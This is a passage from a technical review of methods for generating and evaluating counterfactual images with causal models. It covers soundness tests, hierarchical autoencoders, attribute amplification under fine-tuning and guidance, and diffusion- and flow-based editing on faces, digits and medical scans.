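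The standard does not determine which value in the range is correct. If a classifier's output depends only on grey hair, the probability that ageing changes that output for this man could be 25% or 50%. Because the care set can include only labelled attributes, the standard also does not limit how his smile changes.

Pan and Bareinboim tested a neural causal model on images of coloured digits, some with a blue bar at the top. In one setting, digit and colour are correlated through a hidden cause, and both affect whether there is a bar. Changing a red 3 with a bar to a 6 should leave it red and remove the bar with a probability of at least 0.66. Their model stayed within this range over four runs, but three comparison methods did not. A conditional autoencoder often changed the colour because it used the correlation between digit and colour. Counterfactual generative networks kept both the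 colour and the bar. DEAR, which assumes no hidden confounding, did not preserve the colour.

Some ranges are too wide to be informative. In another setting, changing the color of a 4 from red to green when the image has no bar should add a bar with a probability between 0.12 and 1, so staying within that range is weak evidence of accuracy.

The researchers tested faces using CelebA-HQ, where women make up 71% of the young people but 34% of the old ones. When they edited faces to look older, their model preserved gender in the published examples, while the comparison methods sometimes turned women into men. They judged these results by eye.

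## Measuring fidelity without the true counterfactual, 2023–2024

Pan and Bareinboim judged their edited faces by eye, as Dash and colleagues had done, because no dataset contains the true counterfactual of a real photograph. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposed checking properties that counterfactuals must have in any causal model. A model that violates one of these properties is wrong, and checking for violations doesn't require the true counterfactual.

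They treat the generator as a black box that takes an image x, its attributes pa and the new attributes pa*, and returns

x* = f(x, pa, pa*)

Abduction can happen anywhere inside f, so GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models can all take the same tests.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

The tests come from a 1998 result by David Galles and Pearl about the properties of counterfactuals in causal models. Composition means that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. The ideal generator therefore returns the original image when the attributes stay the same, and the test measures how far a real generator departs from this:

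composition error = d(x, f(x, pa, pa))

Here d is a distance between images, such as the average absolute difference between pixels. Feeding the output back into the generator several times makes small distortions easier to see.

Effectiveness means that the requested change appears. To check this, Monteiro and colleagues use a *pseudo-oracle*, P̂_k, which estimates attribute k from an image. It is usually a neural network trained on real images. The test compares its estimate with the request:

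effectiveness_k = d_k(P̂_k(f(x, pa, pa*)), pa*_k)

d_k is accuracy for categorical attributes and absolute error for numerical ones. Monteiro and colleagues change one attribute at a time and hold the others fixed, so their test covers the image mechanism but not the equations that link the attributes.

Reversibility means that undoing a change restores the original:

reversibility error = d(x, f(f(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa))

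This test is fair only if the true image mechanism is invertible, which Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge is usually hard to know. For example, a photograph of a man after shaving may not show whether he had a goatee or a full beard. A generator that always restores the right beard would have to leave hidden traces of that beard in the clean-shaven picture. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines the three measures the same way.

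### Tests on coloured digits

Monteiro and colleagues first coloured MNIST digits with random hues and used several models to change the digit. They included two models that cannot produce useful counterfactuals. One returns its input unchanged, and the other, an autoencoder without its encoder, generates a random digit with the requested attributes.

| Model | Composition error | Accuracy of the new digit | Reversibility error |
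|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder without encoder | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

A model that returns the original unchanged scores perfectly on two of the tests, and one that ignores the original scores highly on the third. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore calls the measures "merely surrogate measurements" and considers a comparison inconclusive unless one model is clearly better on all three. After ten rounds of the null change, the ordinary autoencoder's composition error had risen from 5.98 to 17.36, close to that of a random digit, so little of the original handwriting was left.

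In another version of the dataset, each digit had its own typical hue. An autoencoder trained on these images often changed the colour along with the digit, and its hue error rose from 1.3% to 10.7% of the hue range. Resampling the training images to make the two independent reduced the error only to 6.4%, because some combinations of digit and hue never occurred. When 1% of the digits had a random hue, the same resampling gave these exceptions more weight and reduced the error to 2.3%.

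The tests on CelebA-HQ faces showed a trade-off between preserving the original image and applying the new attributes. Monteiro and colleagues used an autoencoder with 42 latent variables, arranged from coarse to fine. When they inferred all 42 from the photograph, the composition error was 3.7, but the F1 score for the requested smiles, measured with a smile classifier, was only 0.85. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Inferring just 8 of the variables raised F1 to 0.93 but also raised the composition error to 20.9.

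### Hierarchical autoencoders

De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, developed this kind of autoencoder into an image mechanism for DeepSCM. Pawlowski and colleagues had used one short code per image, which limits the detail it can hold. A hierarchical autoencoder has a stack of codes, z_L to z_1, and its decoder builds the image in stages:

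h_i = h_{i+1} + f_i(z_i, pa)

Here h_i is the decoder's internal state at layer i, which starts coarse and gains detail at each layer. The last state gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel. Each code's distribution depends on the coarser codes above it but not on the attributes, so the codes can serve as exogenous noise.

Abduction infers the codes from coarse to fine and then computes the remaining pixel noise, as DeepSCM does. The counterfactual reuses both, but the decoder now predicts σ as well as μ, so new attributes can also rescale the noise.

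De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also built a version in which the codes do depend on the attributes. The codes then carry part of an attribute's effect to the image, which makes them a mediator. Changing the attributes with the codes fixed gives a direct effect, and updating only the codes gives an indirect one. On digits, combining the two effects generally matched the requested changes more closely but was more likely to lose the original handwriting.

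Like the face model that Monteiro and colleagues tested, these autoencoders tended not to make the requested attribute changes. This happened even in models that used the attributes correctly when generating new images from random codes. The codes inferred from a real image may already contain its old attributes, which would explain why the decoder makes little use of the new ones.

The remedy is *counterfactual fine-tuning*. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues train a predictor q_k for each attribute on real images and then freeze it. They draw random new attribute values, generate the counterfactuals and adjust the image model to increase

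log q_k(requested value of attribute k | x*)

summed over the attributes. A constraint prevents the model's fit to real images from getting worse in the process.

On Morpho-MNIST, the hierarchical model produced the requested digit in 99.5% of cases, compared with 83.2% for the DeepSCM autoencoder. The autoencoder reached 97.9% when trained with more weight on keeping its codes close to their fixed distribution. After changes in thickness, the hierarchical model's intensity error was 1.78 grey levels, compared with 8.31 for the autoencoder, though its thickness error was slightly higher (0.125 against 0.112).

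De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues then generated brain scans from UK Biobank and chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital dataset, both at 192 × 192 pixels. The table shows how well the predictors recovered the requested value before and after fine-tuning. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Requested change | Measure | Before | After |
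|---|---|---|---|
| Brain: sex | AUC | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Brain: total volume | error, ml | 64.1 | 25.5 |
| Brain: ventricle volume | error, ml | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Chest: race | AUC | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Chest: pleural effusion | AUC | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Chest: age | error, years | 10.1 | 6.6 |

Before fine-tuning, requests to change race in a chest X-ray barely changed the predictor's output. Fine-tuning produced large gains, but the predictors that graded the images were also the fine-tuning targets. Any change that moves their output toward the requested value raises the score, including changes that a radiologist would not recognise. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* later used flows to improve such scores on real images.

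Another result looks suspicious in hindsight. When only sex changed, fine-tuning also raised the AUC for race by 0.09 and for disease by 0.04.

### Attribute amplification

Tian Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, found that fine-tuning exaggerates attributes that nobody intervened on. They trained a hierarchical autoencoder on 62,336 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Their causal graph treats race, sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as independent, so changing one should not change the other two. The table gives the predictors' AUC in percent for the original fine-tuning ("hard labels") and the proposed replacement ("soft labels").

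| Change | Fine-tuning | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real images) | – | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race | none | 68.9 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race | hard labels | 99.0 | 99.7 | 96.4 |
| Race | soft labels | 98.7 | 99.5 | 94.3 |
| Sex | none | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Sex | hard labels | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Sex | soft labels | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
| Disease | none | 93.7 | 99.2 | 70.6 |
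| Disease | hard labels | 97.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Disease | soft labels | 93.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 |

The disease predictor scored 97.8% on X-rays edited with hard labels to change the patient's sex, compared with 94.2% on real X-rays. The edits made diseased patients look more diseased and healthy ones look healthier, whereas a faithful edit would have left the disease as hard to recognise as before.

Fine-tuning can exaggerate attributes that the intervention was not supposed to change, because its objective rewards the predictors' confidence in every attribute. Xia and colleagues give the example of a patient with a mild effusion, whose recorded label is "disease" and to whom the predictor assigns a disease probability of 0.65. When the intervention changes the patient's race, fine-tuning also pushes the disease probability towards 1, and the model learns to do this by adding signs of fluid.

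With soft labels, the target for an unaffected attribute is the predictor's output on the original image, so a prediction of 0.65 should stay at 0.65. The intervened attribute and anything it causes keep their hard labels. With soft labels, changing sex raised disease AUC by 0.3 percentage points instead of 3.6, and changing disease no longer raised race AUC, which had previously risen by 3.5 points.

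Xia and colleagues also trained new predictors on the counterfactual images alone and tested them on real X-rays. A sex predictor trained on hard-label images with changed sex reached an AUC of 79.6%, below the 82.2% reached without fine-tuning. The soft-label images gave 90.0%, and real training images gave 99.6%. Yet the hard-label images had scored 99.8% for sex in the effectiveness test, higher than real images, because they exaggerated the features that indicate sex.

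Soft labels do not stop the model from exaggerating the intervened attribute itself. When race was changed, the race predictor still reached 98.7%, about 5 points more than on real images. Because of this exaggeration, an audit with these images may overestimate a classifier's response to race.

A generator that amplifies other attributes can mislead an audit more seriously. Suppose a disease classifier gives a man's X-ray a score of 0.65. A generator fine-tuned with hard labels changes his sex but also adds fluid, and the score rises to 0.80. The audit would attribute the 0.15 increase to sex, even though the classifier responded correctly to the extra fluid. For healthy patients, the score would tend to fall. These shifts could cancel in an average, such as the bias score Dash and colleagues used, but each patient's explanation would still be wrong.

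Soft labels carry the opposite risk. With them, the generator is trained to keep a disease predictor's output constant when sex changes. If that predictor relies partly on sex, the generator can keep the output constant only by changing other features to compensate. An audit of a classifier with the same bias might then find no effect of sex. It is therefore safer to keep the audited classifier, and networks likely to share its biases, out of the generator's training.

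The problem is not confined to autoencoders, since *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports amplification in guided diffusion models too.

### The 2024 benchmark

Earlier comparisons of image mechanisms had mostly used different datasets, causal graphs and measures. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared a single-code autoencoder, a hierarchical autoencoder and a GAN under the same conditions, each with normalising flows for the attributes. The datasets were Morpho-MNIST, CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, and brain scans from ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease.

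CelebA had two causal graphs. The small one contains only smiling and eyeglasses, which do not affect each other. The large one contains age, gender, beard and baldness, with causal links between them. The ADNI graph includes age, sex, a genetic risk factor, brain volume, ventricle volume and slice position.

Melistas and colleagues measured composition and effectiveness but left out reversibility because some of their interventions cannot be undone. They also used FID to measure realism, and counterfactual latent divergence (CLD), which Sanchez and Tsaftaris had introduced, to check that the changes were no larger than necessary. For composition on faces and brains, the table reports LPIPS, a distance based on a pretrained network's features that roughly tracks how different two images look to people.

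| Measure | Single-code autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Composition error (lower is better)* | | | |
| Digits, pixel distance | 2.60 | 0.44 | 3.81 |
| Faces, small graph, LPIPS | 0.295 | 0.063 | 0.290 |
| Faces, large graph, LPIPS | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 |
| Brains, LPIPS | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 |
| *Effectiveness for the changed attribute* | | | |
| Digit, accuracy | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
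| Age of face, F1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Gender of face, F1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Ventricle volume, error | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| *FID (lower is better)* | | | |
| Digits | 10.1 | 5.4 | 35.6 |
| Faces, small graph | 66.4 | 22.0 | 31.6 |
| Faces, large graph | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Brains | 278.2 | 74.7 | 113.7 |

The hierarchical autoencoder did best on most measures. The single-code autoencoder produced blurry images of faces and brains, while the GAN produced sharp images but altered facial features, backgrounds and brain anatomy. CLD scores barely differed between the models; on the large face graph, for example, all three scored between 0.299 and 0.305.

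On the small face graph, the GAN had the lowest pixel error after one null change (115, compared with 129 for the hierarchical autoencoder), although it visibly changed the faces. Melistas and colleagues concluded that pixel distance was uninformative for natural images and relied on LPIPS.

They give two reasons why the hierarchical model outperforms the GAN. Its many layers of codes can store both the overall structure and the fine detail of an image, whereas the GAN passes everything through one latent code. Both autoencoders also carry over pixel noise from the original, which the GAN cannot do. The layers are the better explanation for the composition scores, because reusing the pixel noise would have given both autoencoders an error of exactly zero. The scores therefore probably reflect how well the decoder reconstructs the image.

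The effectiveness scores on faces are also hard to compare because the models were fine-tuned differently. The hierarchical autoencoder's images did not at first reflect the requested attributes, so Melistas and colleagues applied counterfactual fine-tuning, which trained it directly to satisfy attribute predictors. They fine-tuned the GAN only to stay close to the original image. The hierarchical model's effectiveness was then measured with attribute predictors, either the same ones or others. Its lead on digits is more convincing because the fine-tuning problem did not arise there.

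After a change of age, the baldness classifier's F1 was about 0.02 for all three models, probably because bald people are rare in the training data. The hierarchical autoencoder also failed at 256 × 256 pixels. Melistas and colleagues suspect that the predictors' gradients become less useful for fine-tuning as images get larger. They left diffusion models out of the main comparison because nobody had yet adapted them to images with several causally linked attributes.

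### What realism scores reward

On the large face graph, the GAN had the best FID even though it did not preserve people's identity or background. FID compares two sets of images as a whole, so it does not measure whether each counterfactual still shows the same person.

It can also penalise correct answers. For a single normally distributed feature, the squared Fréchet distance that FID uses is

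(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set. Suppose the feature is the intensity of a digit, with intensity = 10 × thickness + u. Making every digit one unit thicker raises the mean intensity by 10, so the correct counterfactuals have a distance of 100 from the originals. A generator that leaves every image unchanged has a distance of 0 and looks perfectly realistic.

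Interventions often produce data outside the observed distribution, which is part of their purpose. If a GAN is used to add a moustache to a woman's face and also makes the face more masculine, its FID may improve even though the counterfactual is wrong.

*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains deepfake detectors, treats intermediate values of FID and image similarity as best, because no difference from the original means that nothing was edited and a very large difference means that the edit destroyed the image. It therefore compares methods across a range of edits, from gentle to aggressive, and rates a method higher if it changes the detector's decision more at the same FID. This is fairer than comparing single scores, but it doesn't show which edit in that range gives the true counterfactual.

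### When the predictor is wrong

Effectiveness scores depend on the accuracy of the predictor used to compute them. Monteiro and colleagues trained such predictors, called pseudo-oracles, on the coloured digits whose hue correlated with the digit, then tested them on digits with independent hues. They classified 90.7% of digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for pseudo-oracles trained on unbiased data. Resampling the biased training data raised accuracy to 96.7%. The biased pseudo-oracles still ranked the counterfactual models in nearly the same order, so they may be adequate for choosing between models, but an audit depends on whether the chosen model's images are correct.

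Even the ranking was wrong in a test with known counterfactuals. *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* (Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, 2025) simulated two brain scans for each of 2,002 people, identical except for a small deformation in one region of one scan. It then used a hierarchical autoencoder and MACAW, a normalising flow, to add the deformation.

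Let z be the true change in the pixels and z̃ the change that the model made. Stanley and colleagues split z̃ into a part along z and a part at right angles to it:

E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²

A = √(‖z̃‖² − E²‖z‖²)

E is 1 when the model makes the full requested change, and A measures the size of all unwanted changes. A model that makes half the requested change and no unwanted changes has E = 0.5 and A = 0.

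A predictor trained to detect the deformation found it in 98.0% of MACAW's images but only 83.9% of the autoencoder's. Comparison with the true scans favored the autoencoder, whose values of E were mostly close to 1 and whose unwanted changes were smaller, while MACAW altered tissue across the brain. The predictor missed the deformation in some of the autoencoder's images even though E was almost exactly 1. In one published example, it gave both models' images a score above 0.99, but MACAW's image was more than twice as far from the true scan (a distance of 203 versus 86). The experiment covers only one kind of small, local deformation, so it doesn't show how often the two methods of evaluation give opposite rankings on real scans.

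### Perfect scores and a wrong counterfactual

A better predictor would not solve the remaining problem. Consider again the mechanism that gives X = U when PA = 0 and X = 2 − U when PA = 1, with U uniform between 0 and 1. For a case with PA = 0 and X = 0.8, this model passes every test:

- Leaving PA at 0 returns 0.8, so the composition error is zero.
- Setting PA to 1 gives 1.2. Values between 1 and 2 occur only when PA = 1, so a perfect predictor confirms the change.
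- Setting PA back to 0 gives 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the reversibility error is zero.

If the true mechanism is X = PA + U, the correct counterfactual is 1.8. The model with that mechanism also gets perfect scores, so the tests cannot distinguish the two models. The same happens with images whenever an invertible model fits the data perfectly and the attributes can be read from the image without error. A face generator that makes wide faces narrow when it adds a moustache can pass all three tests, because it makes them wide again when it removes the moustache.

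Monteiro and colleagues cite a theorem that the three properties are also sufficient to characterise counterfactuals in causal models. Answers with these properties are therefore consistent with some causal model, but not necessarily the one that produced the data. For this reason, the team describes its tests as measuring soundness. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* later proved a related limit, that measures based only on attributes cannot distinguish between methods that render those attributes faithfully.

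## Changing an attribute while keeping the rest of the image, 2025–2026

In 2025, researchers adapted diffusion models to images with several causally linked attributes. Given only the new attributes, these models often make the requested change too weakly. Rasal, Kori and colleagues explain in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* that adding noise during training weakens the association between images and attributes, so the denoiser can learn to ignore the attributes. Guidance strengthens the change, but stronger guidance also causes more unwanted changes to the person, the background or other attributes.

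### Where guidance distorts the image

Diff-SCM needed a separate classifier for its guidance. Ho and Salimans removed that need in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, the software randomly replaces the attributes with an empty token ∅, so one denoiser learns to estimate the noise both with and without them. To generate an image with attributes a*, it combines the two estimates:

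ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + ω · [ε_θ(x_t, t, a*) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary estimate given the attributes. A larger ω extrapolates beyond that estimate, which makes the attributes more visible but often reduces variety and oversaturates colours, as *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes.

In a counterfactual, the distortion enters at the prediction step. Abduction normally uses ω = 1 and prediction a larger weight, so the generator no longer reverses the path by which it recovered the noise. The digits show the effect. Suppose intensity has standard deviation s = 5 around 10 × thickness, while across all digits it is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation S = 10. The digit with thickness 2 and intensity 25 has code 1. With infinitely small steps, guided sampling gives a standard deviation of

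s · (s/S)^(ω−1)

which is 2.5 for ω = 2. Leaving the thickness at 2 therefore returns an intensity of 22.5 instead of 25. At thickness 3, the average result is 33.8 instead of 30, and this digit comes out at 36.3 instead of 35. Guidance has exaggerated the effect of thickness and halved what was unusual about the digit.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that guidance does not sample from a density proportional to p(x | a)^ω · p(x)^(1−ω), contrary to a common account. In this example, that density would have mean 31.4 and standard deviation 3.8, so the sampler overshoots even the exaggerated target.

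### A semantic code

The noise recovered from an image sets only the starting point of generation, and each guided step can move further from the original. Rasal and colleagues therefore split the exogenous noise into two parts. An encoder compresses the image into a semantic code z, which the denoiser receives at every step. Inversion using z and the original attributes then recovers the remaining noise u. To predict the counterfactual, the model keeps z and u and changes only the attributes.

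The tests used CelebA-HQ faces at 64 × 64 pixels. The table shows results for adding or removing eyeglasses. Its third column gives the LPIPS distance between the counterfactual and the model's reconstruction, and the last gives the pixel error after a null change.

| Exogenous noise and guidance | Eyeglasses, F1 | Change from reconstruction | Null-change error |
|---|---|---|---|
| u only, no guidance | 94.1% | 0.119 | 0.034 |
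| u only, ω = 2 | 99.1% | 0.171 | 0.130 |
| u only, ω = 3 | 99.3% | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| u and z, no guidance | 93.3% | 0.077 | 0.007 |
| u and z, ω = 2 | 96.9% | 0.096 | 0.130 |
| u and z, ω = 3 | 97.7% | 0.107 | 0.174 |

The code almost halves the change from the reconstruction but slightly reduces effectiveness. However, at ω = 2 the null-change error is the same with or without the code. The identity score measures change from the reconstruction, so it excludes any changes guidance has already made to the original photograph.

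The code can also preserve attributes that are supposed to change. On Morpho-MNIST, unguided attempts to change the digit succeeded 96.3% of the time with u alone and 83.0% with the code added. A guidance weight of 1.5 raised the success rate with the code to 97.7% but increased the null-change error almost sevenfold. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that z is not guaranteed to be free of information about the attributes, and that different codes can fit the same data but yield different counterfactuals.

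A further version, dynamic abduction, also adjusts the empty token for each image at each step to keep the guided path close to the path found by inversion. It preserved hairstyles, skin tone and backgrounds better.

Some cancer classifiers for mammograms rely on the triangular and circular stickers that mark the skin. One generative model removed 95.2% of the triangles and 91.7% of the circles while holding breast density and cancer status fixed. Edits like these could show how much a classifier relies on the markers.

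### Separate weights for separate attributes

Classifier-free guidance applies one weight, ω, to all the attributes, including the unchanged ones. Adding a smile at ω = 3 therefore also strengthens the signs of the person's sex and age. This attribute amplification comes from the sampling rule, whereas in the hierarchical autoencoders it came from fine-tuning.

In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Tian Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues divide the attributes into groups and give each its own weight:

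ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + Σ_m ω_m · [ε_θ(x_t, t, a*_m) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

Here a*_m keeps the attributes in group m and blanks out the others. One group usually contains the changed attribute and its effects, and the other contains the attributes that should stay the same. The method needs no retraining, but each step takes three runs of the denoiser instead of two.

The table gives classifier AUC in percent on 1,000 CelebA-HQ faces. "Factored" means a weight of 3 for the changed attribute and 1.2 for the others. The last column is the pixel error after making a change and undoing it.

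| Requested change | Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young | Undo error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real images) | – | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.8 | – |
| Smiling | ω = 1 | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| Smiling | ω = 3 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| Smiling | factored | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |
| Young | ω = 1 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 62.3 | 0.115 |
| Young | ω = 3 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 77.7 | 0.261 |
| Young | factored | 86.7 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 0.188 |

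With a single guidance weight, changing the smile made age easier to recognise than in real photographs. Factored guidance prevented this and still changed the smile. The results for changing age were more mixed. Factored guidance made age easier to recognise than in real photographs and sex harder to recognise, at 90.0 compared with 99.2. A faithful edit would leave untouched attributes as recognisable as before, although the paper's summary treats a lower score on them as better.

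On chest X-rays, changing sex with a single guidance weight of 3 raised the AUC of the other attributes by 10.7 points on average, and factored guidance reduced this increase to 0.6 points. On mammograms, changing breast density with a single weight also added circular skin markers. An audit of a cancer classifier that relies on such markers would then wrongly attribute the markers' effect to density.

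The formula assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image. A grey beard is evidence of both age and sex, so adding a separate correction for each attribute counts the beard twice. Xia and colleagues treat Male and Young as independent, although the two attributes have a correlation of −0.33 in CelebA-HQ. They recommend putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group, which removes the double counting but means those attributes can no longer be controlled separately.

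### Causal-Adapter

The models described so far were trained on the dataset being studied. Large text-to-image models can already generate realistic images, but a text prompt is a poor way to specify the volume of a brain ventricle. In *Causal-Adapter* (2026), Tong, Liu and colleagues keep one such model, Stable Diffusion, frozen and train a smaller network beside it.

Attribute values go into both the side network, which feeds corrections into the frozen denoiser, and the prompt, where each attribute has its own learned word, shifted by the attribute's value. An extra training loss pushes the words for different attributes apart. With these measures, the model could add a beard to a woman without also giving her male facial features, as happened when they were left out.

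A separate attribute model computes the effects of an intervention, using a known graph and nonlinear equations with additive Gaussian noise. These equations suit continuous quantities better than binary attributes such as having a beard, because adding a residual can give values other than 0 and 1. Tong and colleagues note that other equations can replace them.

A test of the attribute model used drawings of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. After the light moved, the mean error in shadow length was 0.051 with the correct causal graph, 0.104 with a graph containing a wrong arrow, and 0.235 with no graph. The partly wrong graph was better than none, but the test covered only one wrong graph.

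On the CelebA benchmark with age, gender, beard and baldness, the adapter reduced null-change LPIPS from 0.122, the best earlier result, to 0.017, and FID from 27.9 to 8.2. It was less consistently better at making the intended changes. F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.52 for beards, but the hierarchical autoencoder remained better for age (0.65 against 0.59) and slightly better for baldness. An optional step that restricts each edit to the image regions associated with the changed words lowered FID to 5.2, but it also lowered F1 for baldness from 0.59 to 0.51.

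### Causal reasoning from a language model

Komanduri and Wu (2026), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, also get the causal graph from a pretrained model. Their system, FM-CGM, uses a vision-language model to list concepts in the image, such as gender and facial hair, draw arrows between them, propose an intervention and predict what else would change. Stable Diffusion XL then inverts the image to noise and regenerates it, with extra guidance towards each changed concept in the regions associated with that concept.

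A test on 150 images, half from CelebA-HQ and half from a collection of everyday scenes, compared FM-CGM with two standard inversion methods. A vision-language model judged whether each expected concept was visible. FM-CGM scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.77 and 0.71 for the other two methods, and its images stayed closest to the originals.

The judge used a checklist that the first model had generated. If that model wrongly predicted that changing someone's gender would change their hair colour, an image with different hair would count as a success. The evaluation therefore tests whether the images follow the proposed graph but provides no evidence that the graph is right.

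FM-CGM also has no structural equations for its concepts, as Komanduri and Wu state. Without an equation there is no noise term to infer, so nothing like Joe's unusually high homework score can carry over to the new situation. Instead, the language model generates a plausible consequence of the change based only on the picture.

### Abduction and inversion

Most of these methods run a generator backwards and call the step abduction. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, argue that two different operations share the name:

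- **Abduction** starts from a declared SCM and the observed evidence, and returns the distribution of the exogenous noise that is consistent with both.
- **Inversion** starts from a generator G(z, c) and an image x, and returns a state z for which G(z, c) ≈ x.

Inverting a generator is equivalent to abduction when the generator is the image mechanism of the declared causal model, as in DeepSCM. The result then has whatever guarantees the model's assumptions provide. Inverting a generator trained for another purpose is only a numerical procedure, and a perfect reconstruction does not make the result exogenous noise.

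They separate each method into an attribute mechanism, which computes the new attributes a*, and a *transport* T, which produces the new image. Let ℓ(x) be the attributes that one can read off an image. A transport is faithful if it always delivers what the attribute mechanism requested:

ℓ(T(x, a*)) = a*

Any two faithful transports given the same photograph and the same a* produce images with attributes a*, whatever else the images show. The joint distribution of old and new attributes is therefore identical for both transports, and so is every score computed from it. On such a score, a careful edit does no better than a photograph of a stranger who has the right attributes.

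In practice, transports make only part of the requested change, so their effectiveness scores differ. A gap between two methods' scores measures how much more of the change one made than the other, but it doesn't show which came closer to the true counterfactual.

### Editing without inversion

If inversion guarantees nothing, it may be unnecessary. Vishnubhatla and colleagues test an alternative from image editing called FlowEdit. It uses a flow model, which learns to move between images and noise along straight lines:

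z_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

A network V(z_t, t, a) estimates the direction of travel, ε − x. Inversion would follow V from the image to noise and back again. FlowEdit instead starts at the image and adds up the differences between the directions for the new and old attributes:

dz_t = average over ε of [V(z_t + t(ε − x), t, a*) − V(x + t(ε − x), t, a)] dt

The calculation runs from high t to 0, starting with z_t = x. If a* = a, the two terms are equal at the first step, so z_t does not change, and the same happens at every later step. Setting a* = a therefore returns the original exactly, regardless of the number of steps or noise samples. This does not depend on V being accurate, so it would also hold for an untrained network.

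For the digits, FlowEdit's exact result depends on how much intensity varies at each thickness. If the standard deviation is 5 at both thicknesses, FlowEdit correctly changes an intensity of 25 at thickness 2 to 35 at thickness 3, without recovering any noise. If the standard deviation at thickness 3 is 10 instead, FlowEdit gives about 37.6, whereas the diffusion counterfactual was 40. Applied to every digit of thickness 2, it would produce intensities with a standard deviation of 7.6 instead of 10, which no causal model that fits the data would do. Changing the thickness back to 2 gives 24.6 rather than 25, so the guarantee for null changes doesn't extend to making a change and reversing it.

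Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared the two approaches on CelebA, first with the frozen text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3 and then with a smaller model trained from scratch on the attributes. With the second model, both approaches used the same amount of computation. The table shows F1 for the requested change and LPIPS distance from the original image.

| Model and method | Young, F1 | Young, distance | Bald, F1 | Bald, distance |
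|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, inversion | 0.856 | 0.369 | 0.405 | 0.397 |
| Frozen, FlowEdit | 0.866 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| From scratch, inversion | 0.539 | 0.116 | 0.698 | 0.426 |
| From scratch, FlowEdit | 0.674 | 0.070 | 0.724 | 0.430 |
| From scratch, new random face | 0.569 | 0.495 | 0.700 | 0.517 |

With the frozen model, FlowEdit changed age as successfully as inversion did and kept much more of the photograph, but it hardly ever made anyone bald. Its baldness edits stayed close to the original photographs mostly because they failed. With the model trained from scratch, FlowEdit made people bald slightly more often than inversion did, so the failure was not inherent in the method.

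The model trained from scratch produced nearly the same face for many requests, whoever was in the original photograph, and neither score reflected this. The distance for baldness was about 0.43 with either method, not far below the 0.517 for an unrelated face.

The last experiment used three brain scan slices from each of 91 people in ADNI. The goal was to enlarge the ventricles in the images to the 95th percentile.

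| Measure | Inversion | FlowEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requested enlargement delivered | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance from original with no change requested | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Distance after making and undoing the change | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable images, out of 273 | 15 | 0 |

Neither method is better overall, because inversion made much more of the requested change but sometimes damaged the scan. The paper attributes the large gap in the third row to the exactness proof, but that proof covers only cases where no change is requested, and FlowEdit also had a smaller edit to undo. FlowEdit's distance of 0.022 when no change was requested probably comes from converting the scan to the model's compressed representation and back, since the proof applies to that representation.

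### What a frozen generator's latent state represents

The latent state found by inversion depends on the description paired with the image. Diff-SCM's inversion did not use the original class, so its latent states mixed features specific to each image with the effect of its class.

With a frozen text-to-image model, the prompt specifies the attributes. The latent state has to encode everything the prompt omits, including attributes that the intervention should change. In an SCM, by contrast, the graph determines in advance which causes are excluded from the noise.

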